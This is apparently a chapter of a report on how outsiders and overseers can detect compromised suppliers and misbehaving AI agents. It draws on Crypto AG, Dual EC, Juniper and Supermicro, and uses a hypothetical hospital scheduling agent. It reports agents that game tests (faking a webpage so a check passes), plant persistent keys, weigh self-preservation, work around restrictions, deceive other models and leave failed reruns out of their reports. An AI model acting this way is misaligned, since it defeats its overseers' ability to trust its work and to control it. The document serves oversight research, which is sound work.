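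The Huawei centre combined the supplier's money and access with government vetting and an outside auditor. It worked better than the parliamentary committee had feared. People paid by Huawei produced findings that were very awkward for the company, which was possible partly because the government chose what they examined and Huawei did not control the published reports.

That freedom had limits. The board complained in its 2021 report that a contractual matter had in practice restricted the NCSC's choice of products to inspect. Ernst & Young found that six of the centre's nine hardware requests in 2020 had arrived late, although the board was satisfied that this did no harm. The arrangement was also expensive to copy. At the end of 2020 the centre had 39 staff, nearly all with the highest clearance, to inspect one company's products for one country.

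The 2021 report seems to be the last one published. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that then culture secretary Nadine Dorries decided to shelve the next one. Huawei had promised that from December 2020, the centre would be able to match source code to every official release of its network products sold in Britain. Without the later reports, outsiders can't tell whether it kept that promise.

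## Using evidence from outside the deployment

An inspector sees only what the supplier or the contract lets her see. Other evidence about a supplier may be in company registers, newspapers, published standards and the memories of former staff. Outsiders had well-founded suspicions about a Swiss maker of cipher machines and an American standard for generating random numbers years before anyone had proof, but most customers carried on as before.

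### Crypto AG's hidden owners

For decades, governments sent secret messages to their embassies and armies using machines from Crypto AG, a company near Zug, Switzerland. More than 120 governments bought from it over the years, partly because Switzerland was neutral. The company's founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, had old ties to American intelligence. The National Security Archive (2020) has published papers of the American codebreaker William Friedman, who met Hagelin at a Washington club in 1951. That meeting reportedly led to a "gentlemen's understanding" that gave the United States some control over the machines. When Hagelin retired in 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They signed the agreement in Munich, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020).

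*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel), explains that Crypto AG exported both "strong" and "weak" machines. A weak machine still scrambled and unscrambled messages correctly, so a customer who tested it would have found nothing wrong. But an agency that knew the method could break the code with a realistic amount of work. Greg Miller reported in the Washington Post in 2020 that at times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the US National Security Agency (NSA) decoded. Most of the company's staff did not know that some of its machines were deliberately weak.

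### What the customers suspected

Argentina suspected that its cipher machines were compromised after it lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. According to the CIA's internal history, which Miller quotes, Crypto sent an expert to Buenos Aires. He said that the Americans had probably cracked an outdated voice scrambler but that the main cipher machine was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying Crypto's machines.

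In 1986, President Reagan publicly described Libyan messages about the bombing of a West Berlin nightclub, which suggested that the United States could read Libya's codes. Iran used Crypto machines and knew that Libya did too, but it waited six years before arresting Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman, in Tehran in March 1992. Iran held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, but he couldn't reveal the secret because he didn't know it. Crypto dismissed him soon after his return, and journalists took up his story.

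The publicity led Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia to suspend or cancel contracts, according to Miller. Iran had been suspicious enough to jail a man, but it resumed buying almost at once. In December 1995, the Baltimore Sun published a long account of the NSA's role, including evidence that an NSA cryptographer had attended a design meeting with Crypto in 1975. The company denied everything and stayed in business until 2018.

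### What the Swiss police could not prove

In 1977, Crypto's former head of research and development had given the Swiss federal police a nearly complete account. He told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. He reached the police through senior army officers he knew from his military service.

The police asked the army's signals experts for help, and in 1979 the experts proposed getting a suspect machine from abroad and taking it apart. It took them until 1982 to get one from a neighbouring country. A year later, they reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The machine's circuits didn't match its user manual, but that could have meant tampering or just a poor manual. After that, they concentrated on the machines Switzerland itself was using and had nobody left to investigate possible foreign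 control.

After the Bühler affair, the police investigated again. In 1994, they questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could describe alleged tampering, and the rest had just heard rumours. The police also tried to find out who owned the company, but could trace it only as far as a German-funded foundation in Liechtenstein. In their final report in May 1995, they acknowledged that they had not identified the true owners.

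GPDel found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned Crypto and that the company exported weak machines. The service wanted to use the weaknesses itself, and it told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the company. In 1997, at Crypto's request, the police gave the company a letter summarising their inconclusive investigation. A nervous customer could easily have thought the letter cleared the company. Swissinfo reports that from 2002 Switzerland could read messages from the manipulated machines.

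Proof came only in February 2020, 43 years after the former research head went to the police. According to NPR, Miller had obtained the CIA's secret history of the operation, and the German broadcaster ZDF had a similar account from the BND. GPDel examined the CIA history and had no doubt it was authentic, although some details about Switzerland were wrong.

### Dual EC's unexplained constants

The second case concerns random number generators. Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, so computers need a supply of unpredictable numbers. A generator produces them from a secret number called its state, which it keeps updating. Anyone who learns the state can predict everything the generator produces afterwards, including the keys.

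In 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved four generators, one of which, Dual EC, came from the NSA. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve with a rule for adding points together. Adding P to itself s times gives sP. This is quick to calculate even when s is enormous, but working backwards from sP to s is practically impossible. If the secret state is s, the generator makes two calculations:

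- sQ gives the output, which other people may see.
- sP gives the next secret state.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = dQ. That person could multiply the output by d:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

The result is the next secret state. For example, if d is 3 and s is 5, the output is 5Q. Three times that is 15Q, which equals 5P. The real generator removes 16 bits from each output, so an attacker has to try about 65,000 possible values, which a computer can do very quickly.

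The standard printed P and Q without explaining where Q came from. The designers could have avoided suspicion by deriving Q from a public phrase with a published procedure that gave them no control over the result, and then nobody would have known d. In 2004, NIST's John Kelsey asked a colleague on the drafting committee about Q's origin. The reply, which NIST released ten years later, was that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating Q openly and that the colleague had not been allowed to discuss it publicly.

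Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed the weakness in a short conference talk in August 2007. They chose their own points so that they knew d, then recovered the state from 32 bytes of output. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. They could not show that anyone knew d for the official points, because the points would look the same either way.

NIST kept the Dual EC standard. In September 2013, the New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm a backdoor in it, and within days NIST advised against using it. That December, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had made Dual EC the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

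### How someone altered Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that a review had found "unauthorized code" in the software of its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and governments use to protect their networks. Part of the code let anyone with a hidden password log in as an administrator. Another part let an eavesdropper decrypt private connections between offices.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) compared dozens of versions of the software to find out how the second part worked. Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008, the year after the Microsoft talk, with its own Q, which it didn't explain either. Juniper meant to hide the output from attackers by passing it through a second generator, but a programming error kept that generator from ever running. The same release also lengthened a random value that firewalls exchange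 openly when they connect, from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper enough output for the attack.

In 2012, someone replaced Juniper's Q with a different one. Anyone who knew the matching d could then read the connections. Checkoway and colleagues tested this by putting their own Q in a laboratory firewall and decrypting its traffic. The intruder needed to change little more than one long number. A reviewer who noticed the change would have had no public derivation to show which number was right.

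Juniper had a chance to catch this in 2013. After the Snowden reports, it told customers that its firewalls should be safe because they used their own constants and a second generator. By then, the intruder's constant had been in place for about a year. The statement described the intended design, and apparently nobody compared it with the program customers were running. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had included Dual EC to please the Pentagon, and that hackers linked to China later exploited it by changing the constant.

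### Why the warnings changed so little

Every warning before the proof had a plausible innocent explanation. The discrepancy in the Crypto machine might have been a bad manual, and Q might have been a random point that somebody forgot to document. But a foreign ministry that acted on a warning had to replace its machines at both ends of every connection, and the next supplier might be no better. Many cryptographers also assumed that hardly anyone would use Dual EC because it was so slow. They didn't know that RSA had made it a default.

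The Soviet Union and China distrusted Crypto's links to the West and never bought its machines. They had no proof either, but they could make their own machines.

Better ownership records might have helped Crypto's customers somewhat. The police never found the owners' names, but a buyer could have treated an untraceable owner as reason enough to buy elsewhere. In September 2025, the Swiss parliament approved a register of companies' true owners. The register won't be public, so a foreign customer still couldn't look up its supplier, and a front man could still file false information. An ownership check would also help the hospital. If a company that sells implants owned part of the agent's vendor, an auditor would have reason to examine which implants the agent orders.

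Outsiders could find the weakness in Dual EC only because NIST had published the method. Crypto's customers had no such chance, except for the Swiss government, which could check its machines and even influence their design. GPDel believes that the government never received weak ones. But even a published design doesn't show how someone chose the numbers in it, and a customer who downloads an AI model has the same difficulty with its billions of weights.

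Protecting people who speak up might have brought more witnesses forward. Bühler lost his job, and Kelsey's colleague was under instructions to keep quiet. But the former research head spoke up in 1977, and the police took him seriously. They had no second source to confirm his account, and the Swiss agency that could later have confirmed it misled them. A whistleblower needs legal protection and an investigator who can obtain the records that would confirm the story.

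SB 53, a Californian law in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing safety staff who report a specific danger of catastrophe, and requires the larger developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer at the hospital's vendor who saw a colleague adjust the agent to favour one supplier would have to rely on other laws for protection.

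### Twelve traces that outsiders could look for

Bollinger and colleagues rely mainly on open-source intelligence, the analysis of information anyone can lawfully obtain. They interviewed 14 people in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. They then listed 12 traces and rated each for feasibility (how reliably an analyst could detect it) and value (how much it would reveal).

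| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users share, showing an AI disobeying or manipulating | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low; high with a regulator's access | High |
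| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Public code, leaked keys and unapproved AI tools | High | Medium |
| Reports to AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Vendors' security and lists of software components | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

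The ratings are informed guesses. For example, the high rating of overly thorough work is based mainly on three interviews, the only ones about behaviour. One interviewee imagined that a human attacker would disguise a single function in a program, whereas an AI would disguise the whole program. That difference might help distinguish an AI intruder from a human one, but everyone at the hospital already knows the scheduler is an AI.

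The same applies to monitoring network traffic. One interviewee called this the most reliable strategy available, because few companies can run the most advanced models and any agent that uses one has to contact one of those companies. Monitoring could expose an agent running where nobody expects one, but the hospital's agent contacts its model all day as part of its normal work, so that contact would not look suspicious.

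The pace of activity is the least valuable evidence because it is easy to fake. Interviewees discussed an agent that had been active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, but a later agent could avoid this pattern by pausing at night.

Bollinger and colleagues choose three priorities in their summary: shared conversations, unexpected connections or copies, and explanations that hide what a system is doing. A later chapter keeps shared conversations but replaces the other two with overly thorough work and network traffic. This difference suggests that the ranking after shared conversations isn't settled.

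### Institutional drift in public records

The purchasing records, budgets and filings are more relevant to an agent that gains its position with permission. Even without a break-in, the institution's own paperwork may show its decisions changing. Bollinger and colleagues suggest four signs:

- Purchases become concentrated on fewer suppliers.
- Budgets move away from the institution's stated strategy.
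- Small contract changes keep widening what the system is for.
- Results stop matching the institution's stated aims.

Anyone can find many of these records in government purchasing databases, company reports and regulators' files, or request them from a public body under freedom of information laws. Some go back decades, so an analyst can establish what was normal before the AI was deployed. Bollinger and colleagues argue that the data exist but nobody is searching them for changes caused by AI. They also suggest watching for changes in how organisations describe themselves. For example, a company might start calling its work "AI-driven" instead of "AI-assisted", or stop advertising safety jobs.

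They give no real case in which anyone has detected drift this way. An invented one shows how it might go. Suppose the hospital is public and has to publish its contracts and spending:

| Public record | Year before the agent | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the agent's vendor | None | $200,000 for scheduling; two amendments add ordering and $140,000 |
| Share of implant spending that goes to supplier A | 30% | 48% |
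| Advertisements for scheduling clerks | Two | None |

The amendments tell an outsider roughly when the agent's reach grew, and the missing advertisements hint at growing dependence. Neither is suspicious. The implant spending looks more interesting, but supplier A might have cut its prices for everyone. Economists usually handle this by comparing the change with the change at similar organisations. If supplier A's share rose from 31% to 37% at hospitals without the agent, the extra rise at hospitals with it is

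(48 − 30) − (37 − 31) = 12 percentage points

A gap like that across many hospitals would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with the agent. The agent might have correctly worked out that supplier A was the best value. An investigator could compare prices and check who owns supplier A.

The main advantage of outside evidence is that it allows comparison across hospitals. Each hospital sees only its own orders, and a bias too small to notice there might show up across 200 hospitals. Bollinger and colleagues point out that when a vendor sells the same agent to hundreds of clients, usually only the vendor can see patterns across all of them. Public spending records could give outsiders part of that view without the vendor's cooperation.

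The "medium" rating for value seems fair, and may be generous for some institutions. Private companies publish little about what they buy. An agent may arrive as a feature in software an organisation already pays for, without a new contract. Records also come out months late. US federal agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense is exempt, so an outsider couldn't have used those lists to follow Claude's spread through the Pentagon. The fictional defence ministry in Bollinger and colleagues would presumably also keep most of its supply records secret.

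Public records are also only indirect evidence of a decline in human checking, because they show little about how carefully people checked a decision. Bollinger and colleagues cite accounts of officers in a recent conflict who approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. A record of those approvals would show a human decision each time.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

Conversations that users share are the only trace that anyone already collects on a large scale. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gathers them to look for signs of scheming. Its paper *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never occurs in real use and can't detect an incident as it happens.

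Users often post screenshots or logs when a chatbot or coding agent does something strange. The Observatory collects these posts through online platforms' APIs and searches them for credible incidents. It identified 698 incidents related to scheming in more than 183,000 transcripts shared between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents was 4.9 times as high at the end of this period as at the start.

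In one incident, a model kept up a deception for months. In another, a model got around a restriction by deceiving a second AI model. In a third, a volunteer developer rejected an agent's code change, and the agent published an article attacking him. Bollinger and colleagues consider these behaviours precursors to institutional compromise, but none of the incidents was a catastrophe.

The counts don't measure how often AI systems misbehave. About one transcript in 260 contained an incident, but people are more likely to post a conversation when something went wrong, so the true rate could be far lower. It could also be higher for behaviour that users don't notice, which is the kind that matters most here. Employees who use agents at work may not be allowed to post their logs, and a screenshot can leave out the instruction that prompted the behaviour. The increase over time might reflect worse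 behaviour, but more people were also using agents, and posting such stories may have become more popular.

Some stories may be staged. One interviewee told Bollinger and colleagues about a social network supposedly for AI agents only, where people turned out to be running or directing many of the accounts, and warned that companies can profit from dramatic stories about their own products. Bollinger and colleagues gave the Observatory's method their top rating, but this is not an independent endorsement, because their expert adviser, Tommy Shaffer Shane, was the lead author on the Observatory's paper.

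METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a stricter and much smaller collection, with 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It scores each case for how far the agent knowingly overstepped and for what it did to avoid detection. In 25 of the cases the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the collection.

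### The evidence that stays private

Bollinger and colleagues state that open sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The most informative evidence is private, such as a model's internal records, the logs of its requests to other programs, and cloud companies' bills. Some business customers can even have the model's developer keep no log of what they send and receive. When an institution has gradually lost control of its agent, it matters most whether the agent's recommendations still match what managers want and whether its explanations hold up when checked, and only someone inside can judge either.

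Evidence from outside the deployment may also become scarcer. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's machines leaves almost nothing for an outsider to find. One interviewee added that programmers increasingly keep AI-modified code out of public projects because they don't trust it enough to put their names to it, which removes another source of evidence.

One interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it. In the meantime, Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body, independent of the AI companies, with about $50 million for its first two or three years. It would have no power to demand records, and even the Swiss police, who had more authority, couldn't find out who owned Crypto.

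## Deciding what a finding means

An overseer who does get hold of the private records still has to interpret them. A longer list of permissions proves very little by itself. To separate useful growth from unauthorised accumulation, she can ask whether the task needed the access, whether anyone disclosed it, who approved it, and whether the organisation can reverse it. Here are the answers for three of the changes at the hospital:

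| Change | Needed? | Disclosed? | Approved by | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four supplier logins | Yes, to order stock | Yes | Purchasing | Yes, within a day |
| Manager's password | No | No | Nobody | Yes, once the manager changes it |
| Only current record of what each operation needs | No, since staff could keep a copy | Nobody hid it, but nobody mentioned it | Nobody | Only after weeks of work |

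The password is the clearest breach and the easiest to fix. An auditor looking only for broken rules would have it fixed and stop there, leaving the hospital just as dependent on the agent.

Need is often harder to judge than the table suggests. The SysAdmin benchmark includes an easy case, in which a model has to make a machine accept remote logins only from people with a digital key. If the model also adds its own key to the administrator's account, it can get back in after the task ends, which nobody asked for. But Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that their judges were often as unsure as the models about what a task required. At the hospital, someone could reasonably argue that the agent needs a supplier login only while it is placing an order.

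An approval is also worth less if the approver relied on the agent's own account of what it needed, or saw one request without the total, as seems to have happened at the Pentagon.

### Capability, access, action and intent

People often report evidence for one kind of claim as if it supported another. It helps to keep four of them apart:

| Claim | Example at the hospital | Evidence that could establish it |
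|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can write a convincing false order | A controlled test |
| Access | The manager's password lets the agent into the purchasing system | Someone tries the login |
| Action | The agent used the password to place an order on 3 June | A log that the agent can't edit, compared with the supplier's records |
| Intent | The agent, or someone at the vendor, meant to favour supplier A | Messages or training data that show the aim; repeated trials that change one fact at a time |

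The Oslo bus test showed that access existed but found no misuse. Huawei's engineering faults gave attackers openings but did not show that anyone had introduced the faults on purpose. The AI Security Institute's logs record what Mythos 5 did in great detail, but the institute had switched off the usual filters and given some runs a faulty prompt, so the logs are weaker evidence of what the model would do in ordinary work.

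Intent is the hardest to establish, even when a model writes out its reasoning. In one SysAdmin run, the AI judge gave Claude Opus 4.6 half a point for self-preservation because the model had briefly considered redoing earlier tasks to get above the 70% pass rate that would save it from termination. It didn't redo them, and a passing thought like this is weak evidence of intent. In another run, GPT-5.2 had to restore a machine's connection to a website. It put a copy of the expected page on the machine itself and redirected the site's address there, so the automatic test passed. It stated this plan openly in its reasoning, so it is fairly clear that it meant to pass the test, not to gain lasting control of anything.

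An overseer can limit an agent's access without knowing why the agent gained it. The hospital should change the manager's password whether the agent took it to finish an order, by mistake or for somebody at the vendor. Least privilege depends only on what the task requires, and anyone can check whether a login works. But accusing the vendor of sabotage requires evidence of intent.

Motive still affects how far to look. If somebody tampered with the model, the overseer also has to worry about its past orders and every other hospital that uses it.

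### Bloomberg's report on Supermicro

On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek made a claim that involved all four levels. *The Big Hack* (2018) reported that Chinese spies had reached almost 30 US companies, including Amazon and Apple, through tiny chips hidden on server motherboards. The spies had supposedly added the chips to boards from Supermicro, a Californian company, during manufacturing in China. Amazon was said to have discovered the chips while considering buying Elemental Technologies, a video company that used Supermicro's servers. According to iClarified's *Bloomberg Says China Implanted Spy Chips Into Servers Used by Apple, Amazon* (2018), the alleged discovery came after Elemental sent a few servers to a testing firm in Ontario, Canada.

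Bloomberg said that 17 sources had confirmed the story, and Amazon and Apple rejected it outright, as Tech Monitor (2018) reported. Supermicro denied it too. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December, an outside audit of old and new Supermicro boards found no malicious chips, according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer article in February 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. No public evidence has confirmed that the chips existed.

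The denials don't settle the matter, since Crypto AG falsely denied everything for decades. Having no reason to doubt a company is also weaker evidence than having examined its servers. And if the spies had altered only the boards meant for a few customers, an audit of other boards could easily have missed the altered ones.

The number of sources doesn't settle it either. Seventeen people who each saw an altered board would be very strong evidence, but if most of them had only heard about the same briefing, they would count as little more than one source. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware specialist quoted in the article, later said on the podcast *Risky Business* that the article's technical details resembled the theoretical attacks he had described to the reporter.

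In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (Schneier on Security, 2018), the security expert Bruce Schneier called such an attack plausible but said he didn't think this one was real. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on large numbers of motherboards, a photograph of one would have appeared by then. He added that spies have easier and less obvious ways to put a backdoor in networking equipment. The argument about the photograph has become stronger in the eight years since. A secret investigation might explain why one company kept quiet, but it doesn't easily explain why nobody at almost 30 companies has ever produced a board.

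An altered board, with records showing that it came from a customer's server, would have settled the matter. Independent laboratories could have compared it with Supermicro's design and with other boards from the same batch, then opened the extra chip to find out what it did. The Ontario firm's report, if there was one, would have been the obvious place to start. Recordings of network traffic could have shown whether the chip ever communicated with an outside computer. Identifying who ordered the chip would still have required factory records or a witness.

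Meanwhile, Supermicro's shares lost nearly half their value after the article came out, according to PCrisk's *The Tiny Chip Saga*.

### Why most alarms can be false

A fairly accurate check can still be wrong most of the time if the problem is rare. Take an invented example in which a regulator oversees 10,000 agents and 10 of them have a real problem. The regulator's check catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 2% of the other agents:

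10 × 0.90 = 9 true alarms

9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alarms

9 / (9 + 200) ≈ 4%

So about 96% of the alarms are false. The check is still worth having because it narrows 10,000 agents to 209 and keeps nine of the ten that matter. But it would be a mistake to treat any one of the 209 as guilty because of the alarm alone.

Now suppose the regulator puts those 209 agents through another check that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. It confirms about eight of the nine real problems and wrongly flags about four of the 200 harmless agents:

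8.1 / (8.1 + 4) ≈ 67%

The improvement depends almost entirely on independence. If the new check repeated half of the original false alarms, perhaps because both used the same model, the result would be much worse:

| Checks | Real problems found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Two independent checks | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Two checks that share half their false alarms | 8 | 100 | 7.5% |

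The regulator pays for the extra accuracy by missing about one more real problem.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on which agents the regulator checks. Suppose it runs the original check only on 1,000 agents that hold a password nobody approved, and 5% of those have a real problem. The check gives 45 true alarms and 19 false ones, so 70% of the alarms are real. A single check on agents that already look odd does about as well as two checks on every agent.

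In practice, nobody knows the starting rate, so 10 in 10,000 could be much too high or too low. Azarm and colleagues' correction formula would estimate the number of real problems from the 209 alarms, but it would not identify which agents have them. At such low rates, small errors in its inputs can also change the estimate a lot. If the regulator believed that its check wrongly flagged 2% of harmless agents and the true figure was 2.1%, the formula would give about 21 real problems instead of 10.

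### AI systems as auditors

An organisation with thousands of agents to check will probably use AI for much of the work, but AI judges can flag too much. Even after the researchers had tuned the SysAdmin judge to be less strict, people upheld only 40 of its 51 flags (78%).

That figure wouldn't hold for the regulator's agents, because real problems are rarer among them. The judge wrongly flagged 11 of 2,760 harmless tasks, or 0.4%. At that rate it would raise about 40 false alarms among 9,990 harmless agents, so even if it caught all ten real problems, only a fifth of its alarms would be right.

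AI auditors may also be lenient towards work that resembles their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Judges favoured other models from their own family by about as much. The bias was slightly smaller when the judges knew which model had written each answer, so hiding names may not help. A newer model may not help either. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

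Some of this apparent favouritism is probably poor judgment. A model that gets a hard problem wrong may also fail to see why its answer is wrong, and it would make the same mistake about anyone's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using similarly capable models as a baseline. The measured bias fell by almost 99% on average on a set of mathematics problems, but seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for themselves on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

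None of these studies tested whether a model overlooks misconduct by other models in its family, which is what an auditor would want to know. In SysAdmin, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged itself more often than it flagged any other model, which is a small piece of evidence against a simple version of that worry. Spotting a forbidden command may be easier to do fairly than ranking two essays. Still, two models from one family could share a blind spot even if neither favours the other, so it makes sense to have a person or another developer's model do the confirming check.

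An AI auditor may also do the work badly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra gave the models too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An auditor that made this mistake at the hospital might report that the scheduling agent refused to explain an order when the audit had cut the explanation off.

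Reports from AI systems can also mislead in a way that looks less innocent, by playing down or omitting repeated runs. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a better training technique. Both struggled to make progress and reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. One model barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and the other left them out, so the researchers had to check every result themselves. An auditor that repeats a test and reports only the most striking run could make a harmless agent look harmful, or the reverse. The overseer should therefore take the number of runs from the log, not from the auditor's summary.

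### The case against too much suspicion

All this checking has drawbacks even when it works. If a person needs four hours to investigate each of the regulator's 209 alarms, the total is 836 hours, or about 93 hours for each of the nine real problems. The staff will also get used to false alarms and may dismiss a real one. Most of the agents they investigate will have gained access because they were useful, and the people who use them will lose some of that benefit during the investigation.

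A more basic objection is that if bad work counts against an agent and good work counts only as a sign that it is hiding something, no record could ever clear it. An observation is evidence only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. A year of good scheduling should therefore barely change an auditor's opinion in either direction, while an unexplained password should change it somewhat.

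On the day of the Bloomberg report, Schneier made a similar point about hardware in *Chinese Supply Chain Hardware Attack* (Schneier on Security, 2018). He wrote that anyone involved in making a product can subvert its security, and that buying only American parts would be vastly more expensive. Buyers therefore have to rely on suppliers they can't really trust. He was describing an unsolved problem, and it doesn't excuse skipping checks. But an organisation that refused every agent it couldn't fully verify would have no agents, and would have to refuse most of its other software for the same reason.

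### Asking, restricting, suspending and disclosing

An overseer has options between ignoring an alarm and switching the agent off. The possible responses differ in what is lost if the suspicion is wrong and in what happens if she delays them.

| Response | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whoever approved the access, or the supplier | A few hours and some annoyance | Logs expire and people forget |
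| Restrict the agent's access | Slower work; some tasks fail | The agent can keep using the access |
| Suspend the agent | Lost work, such as cancelled operations | Any harm continues, and dependence may grow |
| Disclose the finding to other customers, a regulator or the public | Damage to the supplier, and possibly a lawsuit | Other customers stay exposed |

Some invented figures show how the strength of the evidence affects the choice. Suppose a real problem would cost the hospital $1 million. Restricting the agent costs $2,000 and would prevent half of the loss, while suspending it costs $120,000 and would prevent all of it. The net benefit is the expected loss prevented minus the cost of the response:

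| Chance that the problem is real | Restrict | Suspend |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, after one check | $20,000 − $2,000 = $18,000 | $40,000 − $120,000 = −$80,000 |
| 67%, after two independent checks | $335,000 − $2,000 = $333,000 | $670,000 − $120,000 = $550,000 |

One alarm justifies restricting the agent but not suspending it, and suspension becomes the better choice only after the independent confirmation. A real hospital couldn't put a dollar value on patient safety this neatly, and if the possible harm were much worse, suspending the agent on a 4% chance could be reasonable. Even so, reversible steps that cause little disruption need much less proof than highly disruptive ones.

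Restricting an agent has its own risks. Anthropic found that Claude often worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so the overseer has to check that the restriction blocks what it was meant to block and that the agent hasn't found another way to do the same thing.

She should copy the logs before doing anything the agent or its supplier would notice, because a hasty clean-up like Vodafone's can alert whoever is responsible. Asking questions can also warn a guilty supplier, which may keep giving innocent explanations for a long time, as Volkswagen did. It helps to ask for something she can check, such as the written approval for a login, and to set a date after which she will restrict access anyway. If patients are in danger, she shouldn't leave the agent running just to collect better evidence.

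Disclosure is the hardest of the four to reverse, so it matters whom the hospital's auditor tells first and exactly what she says. Andres Freund reported the XZ backdoor to Debian's security team before he told the public, and he had code that anyone could then examine. If the log shows that the agent used a password nobody had approved, the auditor could tell other customers that. She couldn't yet tell them that the vendor was rigging orders, but they would still know enough to check their own passwords.
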